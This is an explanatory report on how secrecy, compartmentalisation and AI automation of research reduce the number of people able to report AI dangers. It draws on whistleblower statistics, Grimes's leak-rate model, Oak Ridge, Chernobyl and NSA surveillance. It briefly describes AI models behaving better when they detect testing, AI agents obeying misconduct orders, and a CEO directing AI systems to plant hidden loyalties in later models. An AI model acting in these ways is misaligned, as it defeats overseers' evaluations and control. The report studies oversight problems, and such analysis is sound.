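# How secrecy and automated research could leave fewer people able to report AI dangers

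## How secrecy and automation reduce the number of people who can report a danger

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually learn of a danger in their systems before anyone else, because they run the first tests and keep the logs. They also use models for their own work, whether or not the public can use them, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders therefore depend on what a company chooses to disclose and what its staff are willing to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats staff disclosures as one way that risks come to light, and cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies called for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

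A right to warn helps only people who know of a danger. Security compartments, need-to-know access, national-security classification, and handing research work to AI systems can each reduce the number of people who know.

In this report, a danger sign is evidence, such as a test result, a log or an incident, that an AI system is or may become seriously harmful. One example is the part that AI agents played in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A witness is a person who has seen a danger sign and knows enough to recognise it as one. This excludes an engineer who stores a log without understanding it and an expert who would understand the log but cannot open it.

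### From danger sign to warning

A sign of danger leads to a useful warning only if every step in between succeeds. The sign has to exist in a form that someone could examine. A person has to see it, recognise what it means, decide to speak, and reach someone with the power to act.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and only two were definitely outsiders. At least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample contains only people whose warnings got out, most of them famous, so it cannot show how many others dropped out before that point. Still, access and understanding look close to preconditions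 for getting a warning out.

A compartment is a project or body of information open only to people on an access list. An organisation "reads in" a person when it formally admits them to the compartment. No one else has access, whatever their seniority or expertise, so compartments mainly affect the second step by reducing the number of people who see the sign.

A need-to-know rule gives people only the information their own task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. It can also keep them from recognizing a danger, because someone who sees one piece of the evidence may lack the context that would make it alarming. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, quotes the philosopher M Dentith as saying that a secret operation can involve many people of whom only a few know its full extent or aim. For example, staff at an intelligence agency may process data every day without knowing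 that the agency obtained it illegally.

AI companies have a serious reason for both kinds of restriction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the risk that employees or contractors with privileged access will misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models. It notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. Each time a company takes away someone's access, it lowers this risk a little but also loses a possible witness. OpenAI, for example, has limited what its own staff can see.

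Classified information is restricted by law to people with a government security clearance. Classified projects normally use compartments and need-to-know rules as well, so fewer people see a sign of danger. Classification also makes the danger harder to report, because a witness who tells an uncleared person may commit a crime, which can deter them from speaking, and many people who might otherwise act on a warning cannot lawfully hear it. That can include an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests models or examines incidents, if its staff lack the right clearance.

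Automation can reduce the number of people who see a danger even when nobody intends secrecy. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. Its work leaves a transcript, a record of what it wrote and did. This may include its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A transcript may therefore contain detailed signs of danger that no person ever reads. Companies try to address this with monitors, software that reads transcripts and flags suspicious behaviour to people. A monitor is usually another AI model, and people then see little beyond what it flags.

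The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems take over research and development, employees may also lose the hands-on understanding they would need to spot misconduct, such as a breach of the company's safety rules. It recommends that companies train AI systems to report misconduct themselves, but concedes that these systems might raise so many false alarms that people miss the true reports.

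Automation also removes witnesses, because a human subordinate who receives an improper order is a witness to it. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, builds on earlier experiments suggesting that people are more likely to ask AI agents than human agents to engage in profitable misconduct, and that AI agents are more likely to comply. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which a chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could direct those systems to build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models without any other human knowing.

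### The chance of at least one report

A simple formula shows what is at stake when the circle shrinks. Let n be the number of witnesses, the people who have both seen the danger sign and recognised it. Let p be the probability that any one of them decides to speak and reaches someone able to act. A single witness fails to deliver a warning with probability 1 − p. If the witnesses behave independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one report is

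1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Witnesses (n) | Chance of a report if p = 0.5% | Chance of a report if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 39% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% |

The chance of a report does not fall in proportion to the number of witnesses, n. If each witness has a 0.5% chance of reporting, p, a cut from 1,000 witnesses to 500 lowers the chance of a report only from 99% to 92%, and an organisation might reasonably conclude that restricting access does not reduce safety. A cut from 100 to 50 lowers it from 39% to 22%. About 600 witnesses are enough for a 95% chance and about 140 for a 50% chance. Well below 140, the chance is roughly n times p, so halving the number of witnesses roughly halves the chance of a report. If n is zero, as it could be where agents do the work and nobody reads the transcripts, there is no chance of a report whatever the value of p, and laws that protect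 whistleblowers cannot change that.

The figure of 0.5% for p is an assumption, and it is far lower than the reporting rate found by the polling company Gallup. In Gallup's survey, 43% of employees who knew of unethical behaviour at work had reported it. If p were that high, twenty witnesses would make a report virtually certain. But half of those who reported told their manager, and a manager inside the compartment may be the person who approved the project. Warnings that have an effect tend to go beyond the manager. In the cases that Beri and Baker collected, half of the first reports and at least 83% of the last ones went outside the organisation. The p in the formula is the chance that a witness's concern reaches someone who can and will act, and getting it that far often involves considerable personal risk. It could easily be a small fraction of Gallup's figure, though how small is a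 guess.

### When no one holds all the evidence

The formula takes the number of witnesses as given. Need-to-know can make that number much smaller than the number of people who know *something*.

A danger may be apparent only to someone who knows facts held by different teams. For example, a test team might know that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. An infrastructure team might know that the same model can access the passwords for the company's servers, and a third team might know that managers plan to switch off the monitor for a week to save money. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but a person who knew all three would be worried.

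Suppose the company has 1,000 staff, and each fact is known independently to half of them. Then about 125 people (1,000 × ½ × ½ × ½) know all three facts, and at p = 0.5% the chance of a report is about 47%. Now suppose that need-to-know rules confine each fact to a tenth of the staff. The expected number of people who know all three falls to one (1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10), the chance that nobody does is more than one in three, and the chance of a report drops to about 0.5%. Each team still has about a hundred members who know its fact, so the company seems to have plenty of informed people if each fact is considered separately.

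Security staff design compartments to keep sensitive facts apart, so the facts would not spread independently, and an ordinary employee would be less likely to know several of them than this calculation implies. Senior managers are on many access lists at once. The people best placed to combine the facts may therefore be those who authorised the work, and they have the most to lose from a warning. Colleagues can ordinarily piece together in conversation what none of them knows alone, but need-to-know rules forbid those conversations.

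### Short lists make sources easier to find

The calculation so far assumes that p stays at 0.5% however short the list is. But p would probably fall as the list gets shorter, because anyone investigating a leak starts by asking who had access, and each person on a short list is easier to identify.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, a February 2026 news item based on reporting by The Information, reports that when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team feeds the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The software identifies files or channels that contain the published information and lists who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught a leaker this way. If only twenty people could open a document, an investigator could interview all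 of them within days, which would be much harder with 1,000.

Split evidence makes this worse, because the employee who understands the danger best is also the easiest to identify. A warning that combines three facts points to whoever is on all three access lists, which in the example above is about one person.

Witnesses have reason to fear retaliation. Beri and Baker found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered it, most commonly as harassment or dismissal, and that fear of it affected at least 43%. They give ranges because some cases lack data. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* reports surveys of US federal employees from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report also perceived threats or reprisals.

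Anonymity is the natural defence, and insiders in the technology industry seem to be turning to it. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases at AI and large technology companies. But anonymity gives little protection in a group of twenty. If fear of exposure cuts each witness's chance of reporting from 0.5% to 0.1%, the chance that any of the twenty reports is about 2%. Reducing the number of witnesses from 1,000 to 20, a factor of 50, would then reduce the expected number of reports by a factor of 250, from 5 to 0.02.

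Selection may lower p further, since the people who draw up a short list can choose those who are loyal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this possibility when it discusses interviewing employees to check whether a country or company is keeping to a treaty. With enough compartmentalisation and loyalty, everyone who knows of a violation might be willing to lie about it. However, a member of a group of twenty cannot easily assume that somebody else will speak up, which may make a conscientious person more likely to do so. This seems unlikely to outweigh the fear of being found out, but the balance could differ between workplaces.

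### Grimes's estimate of how often secrets leak

Historical cases can be used to estimate p. The best-known attempt is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016). Grimes studied how long the many people needed for popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, could have kept quiet.

Grimes took N for the number of people in on a secret and p for the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year. The chance of at least one exposure in a year is then φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same expression as above. He treated exposures as rare, independent events (a Poisson process), which gives the probability L that the secret has failed after t years:

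L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

He estimated the leak rate, p, from three programmes that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, then solved the formula for p.

| Exposed programme | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
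| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four in a million, for his predictions to favour the secret-keepers. At that rate, a secret that needs constant upkeep has less than a 5% chance of exposure over five years if no more than about 2,500 people share it. The limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. Grimes concluded that secrets that last probably do so because few people share them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

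Grimes's paper contained a mathematical mistake. Three days after publication, a reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the first equation holds only if the number of people stays constant. Where Grimes let the group shrink as its members died, his curves showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, published in March, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which did not change the results for groups of constant size.

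The corrected formula still uses φ as a rate, although φ is a probability and cannot exceed one. With years as the unit, no secret can therefore reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years, even if the whole world shares it. Grimes estimated in 2016 that a secret shared by 714,000 drug-company employees would reach that chance in 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the leak rate with weeks as the unit and estimated 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees. The choice of unit makes almost no difference for groups of a few hundred.

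The weak data are a bigger problem. The estimates come from only three cases, and the highest is 60 times the lowest. For a group of 1,000, the lowest implies a 0.4% chance of exposure within a year and the highest implies a 20% chance. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied to critics that three estimates were better than none.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, treated the mathematical mistake as the main fault, but also dismissed the headcounts as guesswork. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, but the number who knew about PRISM may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes conceded this, and defended the choice as a way to get the lowest plausible rate. However, the leak rate depends on the headcount used. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.04% a year, and if 30 knew,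 about 0.4%. A rate averaged over a workforce that mostly did not know the secret cannot describe a group of twenty people who all know it.

Hagen also argues that the estimate may be too high, because Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Including those that never did would lower it by an amount nobody can know. Hagen disputes the length of the Tuskegee case too. Grimes counted from 1947, when he judged that the study had become unethical because penicillin could by then cure the men, but the deception began in 1932. Counting all forty years lowers the Tuskegee estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

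Hagen's most useful criticism is of the assumption that any leak is enough to end a secret. Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed the Tuskegee study, had tried several times before he succeeded. A group that included Bill Jenkins, who also worked for the Public Health Service, had sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997. These people saw the wrong, recognised it and spoke, but these warnings did not expose it. Grimes's p is therefore closer to a rate of successful exposure than to a rate at which people talk.

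Dentith also noticed that the people who exposed the programmes in the three cases worked in or around the institution and came across the wrongdoing without having taken part in it. Hagen reports this as a flaw in Grimes's model. For the question of AI dangers, it may be the most important detail in the debate, because compartments shut out people such as these, who work near a project but have no task in it.

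### Why the numbers illustrate and do not forecast

All of these calculations assume that each witness decides alone, but colleagues share managers, lawyers, stock options and a sense of what is normal, and they watch one another, so they tend to speak up or stay silent together. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Signing a policy statement alongside one's own boss is much easier than reporting a danger sign, but the episode does show employees speaking up as a group.

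Suppose instead that in nine workplaces out of ten the atmosphere keeps everyone from reporting, and that in the tenth each witness reports with probability 5%. The average p is still 0.5%, but the chance of a report falls from 99% to 10% with 1,000 witnesses, and from 10% to about 6% with twenty. Correlation lowers the chance most in large groups, because the formula counts a thousand separate chances when there may be only one. A long access list therefore protects less than the first table suggests, and shortening it may reduce the chance of a report by less than the table implies, at least in a workplace where nobody would have reported anyway.

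The chance of a warning also depends on which people have access. Hagen recounts that a telephone technician and two NSA employees disclosed parts of the agency's mass surveillance, to little effect, before Edward Snowden disclosed it with documents in 2013. Harry Markopolos, one of the two outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample, reported Bernard Madoff's fraud without having worked for him. If a company removed access for the one engineer who reads the transcripts and keeps copies, it could lose most of its chance of a warning, while removing 900 people who never look at the safety tests could reduce that chance very little.

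## Nuclear hazards kept from workers: Oak Ridge and the Soviet RBMK reactor

Access lists can exclude people who work beside a danger, as happened in two nuclear programmes where others knew of the hazard. During the Second World War, workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, prepared to store enriched uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction. Operators of Soviet RBMK reactors, the type at Chernobyl, did not know that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power.

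### Who knew what in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, imposed a strict need-to-know rule, and badge colors showed how much each person was allowed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb.

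Many Manhattan Project employees learned what they had been working on only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944, and turnover was so high that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), which draws on a once-secret personnel report. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, or about 2% of the peak workforce. Scientists elsewhere, notably in Chicago, also knew the project's purpose, and the total number of people who knew is uncertain.

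Some people guessed that the project involved fission. A Princeton student whom recruiters approached in 1943 told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, that he asked friends in classified work what Oak Ridge was for. They would not say, but suggested that he look through recent chemistry journals, where he found the discovery of fission. But someone who knew the project involved fission could not tell from that alone how much uranium could safely be kept in one room, and asking was risky. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* that staff were threatened with imprisonment if they called uranium anything but its code name, "Tuballoy".

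J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, thought that scientists could not solve the bomb's problems if each saw only a fragment of the work. He insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory, including a regular colloquium for the scientific staff, and Groves reluctantly tolerated it. In his 1976 memoir *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes newcomers gathering at the only blackboard while Robert Serber explained everything that theorists in Berkeley had worked out about the bomb.

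This openness did not reach everyone. The Army sent young technicians to run the laboratory's IBM calculating machines and told them nothing about the numbers on the cards. In nine months they finished three problems. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from security for him to explain what the calculations were for. Over three months the group finished nine problems, worked nights without supervision and invented better methods. Feynman credits the explanation alone, but the change of manager probably helped too, since his predecessor had neglected the group to play with the machines. Still, technicians who do not know what a number stands for are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

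Groves had reason to worry about openness. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. But compartmentalization didn't stop people from talking. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. The Oak Ridge plants existed to separate the two. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If enough uranium-235 is close together (a critical mass), the reaction keeps itself going. Water greatly reduces the amount needed because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones.

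According to Feynman, Army officers knew that a bomb would take about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that a reaction needs far less uranium in water. Feynman says it needs a hundredth as much. Later measurements give about 0.8 kilograms in water and a little over 20 for the solid metal, so the factor is nearer thirty, but the officers' reasoning was wrong either way. Feynman also talks of the plant blowing up, but a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby was more likely. Such an accident happened at Y-12 in June 1958, when uranium solution ran into a drum and irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

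Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, noticed an explosion hazard at Oak Ridge while investigating a different problem. Chemists there kept getting wrong results when they measured how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and instructions from Los Alamos had not helped. Segrè asked to go and watch them. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos, but he insisted that the measurements would never be right otherwise. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They said yes and saw no reason not to, so Segrè raised the possibility that it would explode.

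The plant was then producing only tiny amounts of uranium-235 and practising the chemistry, so the bottle was probably harmless. The danger was in how the workers would handle the enriched material once it arrived. Many people must have seen such bottles, but Segrè was the first who knew they could become dangerous. According to Feynman, the Army's first reaction was that Segrè's visit proved the secrecy policy right, because somebody had let information in and now everyone was upset.

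Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note every place where material was supposed to collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together. One group worked on solutions and Feynman's worked on dry powder. Feynman took the results to the plant and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall.

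Staff could easily reduce the danger by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without the physics, to keep the information compartmentalized. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules unless they understood why they worked, and that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Oppenheimer had suggested the point about responsibility before the trip. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let Feynman explain the physics.

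Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants. When Feynman returned a few months later to review the drawings, he could not read them. The engineers assured him that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found a flaw. Feynman had chosen the symbol by luck, but the engineers could see the flaw once he asked because by then they knew what a stuck valve could do.

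The story's accuracy is hard to establish. Feynman told it for entertainment some thirty years later, and he had surely polished the dialogue. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on Feynman's wartime work, also says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent an accident, but its source may be Feynman. Two histories from the weapons laboratories mention neither his visit nor Segrè's.

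Other sources support the background to Feynman's account. In an essay in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), a Los Alamos training manual, the physicist Hugh Paxton explains that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on avoiding accidental chain reactions, because the experiments had to wait until enough material existed. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* dates Oak Ridge's research group on the problem to late 1945. That is later than Feynman's account suggests, but both could be true, because his groups made calculations and this one went on to do experiments.

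Feynman's claim that his audience at Oak Ridge had never heard of any of this cannot apply to the whole site. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, recount how a crew there started a reactor in the early hours of 4 November 1943. That crew, who worked a few miles from the chemists with the bottles, understood slow neutrons very well, since the graphite in such a reactor is there to slow neutrons.

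Secrecy therefore caused only part of the hazard. It kept workers from learning that water makes a small quantity dangerous, a general fact that was enough to alarm Segrè on sight. Openness could not have given them the exact safe amounts, because nobody had measured those yet. Haste was a separate cause of harm. Paxton says that because of wartime urgency, experimenters at Los Alamos brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction by hand, and continued until a second fatal accident killed Louis Slotin in 1946. Slotin had helped start the Oak Ridge reactor and knew the danger as well as anyone.

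### The fear of igniting the atmosphere, and Szilard's petition

The largest danger anyone in the project considered was never hidden from the people best able to judge it. In 1942 Edward Teller told a small group of theorists in Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the fire might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. For the fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the gas faster than the gas radiated its heat away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later compared the two rates in detail and found that the gas would lose heat faster than fusion could supply it. In their report, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

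These were the right people to ask, but there were only a few of them, all from the project, and no outsider could check their work. The rest of the world shared the risk without knowing about it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory and whom Oppenheimer had consulted about the atmosphere, made a similar decision on a smaller scale in 1942, when he let Enrico Fermi build the first reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton knew a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster, and decided not to tell the university's president. Both judgements turned out well, which is some evidence that a few able people can be enough when the physics is well understood, though two cases do not prove much.

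Objections raised inside the project had little effect. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version. At Los Alamos, Teller declined to circulate it after talking to Oppenheimer. The signatories sent the petition through official channels to Groves, who held it until 1 August and then passed it to the office of the Secretary of War. Truman apparently never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the text after Hiroshima, the Army classified it as secret.

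The petition was about how to use the bomb, not about a technical fault, and Truman might well have ignored it. Still, the signatories had the knowledge to give a warning and were willing to sign it. The warning did not reach someone with the power to act because the only lawful route ran through the man whose project they were questioning.

### What RBMK operators were not told

The fullest account of the Soviet case is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, a report by a safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg.

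The RBMK is a large power reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons and boiling water to remove heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam the reaction can speed up, which makes more steam. Operators limit the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. The steam effect can become stronger when fewer rods are in the core.

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, in Leningrad, released radioactive material. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had made a fuel channel fail. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing, because the experts who met after the accident had concentrated on the reactor's design. In 1976 they called for urgent work on whether the emergency shutdown system could cope with a sudden surge of steam, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster system.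 Nobody acted on these recommendations before Chernobyl, and nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMKs what had really caused the accident.

The plants did receive new rules, which required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to continue with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and to shut down below 15. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought these limits were meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. They did not realise that with too few rods the reactor could become violently unstable. The colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted the same arrangement, in which workers were given rules without the physics behind them, and Feynman's objection to it applies here too.

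The design of the rods was a second danger sign. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod fully took 18 seconds. As it came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorbing part could slow it. Research after the accident indicated that with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

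Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. The commissions in charge of the two startups proposed remedies. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said he would change the design and restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Neither happened, which the IAEA group attributed to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

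Several organisations therefore knew of the effect more than two years before the accident, and every RBMK plant had received some notice of it. But Shteynberg's commission found that the designers never told operating staff how dangerous the reactor could be, and thought the designers had not worked this out themselves.

On the night of 26 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it spun to a stop. They meant to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, could reach only 200, and went ahead anyway. They had withdrawn almost all the control rods, leaving well under the required minimum of 15, and probably did not know how far under it they were. The computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each result, and became unreliable during the test. Shortly after the test began, the emergency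 system drove the rods in, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA group was not certain what started the surge, but thought the rods had probably been decisive.

### How INSAG-7 revised the blame

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. They admitted the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time, but did not mention the flaw in the control rods. This secrecy also misled the IAEA's outside advisers, who found the explanation plausible and did not try to construct another.

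Some foreign analysts found that the steam effect alone did not reproduce the surge and proposed that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. People inside the Soviet nuclear regulator were reaching similar conclusions. One former official told Nuclear Engineering International that they had informed the regulator's chairman in 1989 that the evidence contradicted the Vienna account. Alexander Yadrikhinsky, an inspector there, had traced the accident to the designers' violations of safety rules, including the defect in the rods. Shteynberg's commission began work in 1990 and reported in 1991.

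In 1992, INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The group shifted the main emphasis to the reactor's design and called it reprehensible that the rod defect had gone uncorrected for so long. But it still criticised the staff for changing the test on the spot, and for leaving the rods where they could not have stopped the reactor quickly even if their design had been sound. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and went to prison for it, disputed parts of this account in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that the slowing pumps could not have set off the surge, because the flow of water fell by only 10% over 36 seconds and the automatic controls compensated. Dyatlov had an obvious interest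 in the answer, though the group itself had left the question open.

The design of the rods and the slow shutdown system had causes other than secrecy. The designers accepted a strong steam effect to get more energy from each load of fuel, and they provided no alarm for a shortage of rods. Haste also contributed, since Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without the turbine test that should have been done first. Regulation was also weak, because until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

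The evidence that secrecy did harm is strongest for Leningrad, where the official cause was doubtful and operators elsewhere never learned the real one. It is weaker for the rod effect, because the chief designer told the plants about it, and the failure to follow up looks more like neglect. Concealment is again the better explanation for why Soviet experts in Vienna blamed the operators after the Chernobyl accident. The designers had announced their main technical fixes within six weeks of the accident, so they had a good idea by then of what was wrong with the reactor.

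Operators who knew that the emergency system could raise the power when the rods were out would have had a strong reason to stop the test, though they might still have made mistakes. The designers who knew this had been free to act for years, but a correction would have been more expensive and embarrassing for them than for anyone else.

### How far this applies to AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has used the Manhattan Project as an analogy for secret AI development. The Oak Ridge episode is an imperfect fit for AI because the danger there was already understood. A correct theory let Segrè recognise it at a glance, and his colleagues could calculate how much uranium was safe, but secrecy kept this knowledge from the people who needed it. AI researchers have no equivalent of a critical mass, so they cannot calculate how capable a model can become before it is dangerous, or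 how long a company can safely leave a monitor switched off. Even if a company let all its staff share what they knew, they might not find the answer.

Compartments probably do more harm in AI than in nuclear work, even though there is less knowledge to withhold. Without a theory, people have to recognise danger by comparing odd observations, and need-to-know rules may divide those observations among several teams. A company also cannot rely on a few insiders to settle the matter, as theorists settled whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because there is no agreed calculation for them to do.

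The RBMK is a closer parallel. Its engineers had an odd measurement, only partly understood what it implied, and believed the conditions in which it mattered would not arise. An AI company could treat a worrying test result the same way if the behaviour appeared only in an unusual setting. It could also give its staff a rule, such as never running a certain model without a monitor, and keep the reason secret from them. Staff who think the rule exists to save money or tidy up the records are more likely to waive it when a deadline is close.

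An AI model can be harder to check than a reactor because it may behave better when it detects a test. A second test that finds nothing is therefore weak reassurance, whereas anyone who repeated the measurement at Ignalina would have seen the same effect. But evidence about AI is easier to share with specialists. Segrè had to travel to Tennessee to see the bottle, and the Army nearly stopped him, while a company can send a transcript to a specialist in seconds if the specialist is on the access list.

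## The NSA's secret surveillance programme, 2001 to 2007

In the President's Surveillance Program, which the NSA code-named Stellar Wind, secrecy kept facts from people whose job was to check whether the work was lawful, rather than from people who worked near a danger, as at Oak Ridge and in the Soviet reactor programme.

President George W. Bush started the programme on 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required the government to get an order from a secret court before it tapped communications inside the United States. Bush authorised the NSA to act without one. The agency collected the content of calls and emails that it linked to terrorism and that had at least one end abroad. It also collected metadata, the records of who had contacted whom, in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation every few weeks,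 normally with the attorney general's certification that it was lawful.

### A long list of operators and a short list of reviewers

Many people were cleared for Stellar Wind, even in its first weeks. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), in a draft report that leaked in 2013, counted about 90 NSA employees with access after one week. The access list passed 190 names within 30 days and 500 by June 2002, and by January 2007 the agency had cleared 3,033 people. Nearly two-thirds of them worked for the NSA, and most of the others worked for the CIA or the FBI.

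Few people who might judge the programme were cleared to know about it. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, could clear the staff who ran it, but he needed White House approval to clear lawyers in other departments, judges, members of Congress or his own inspector general. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney, controlled this access.

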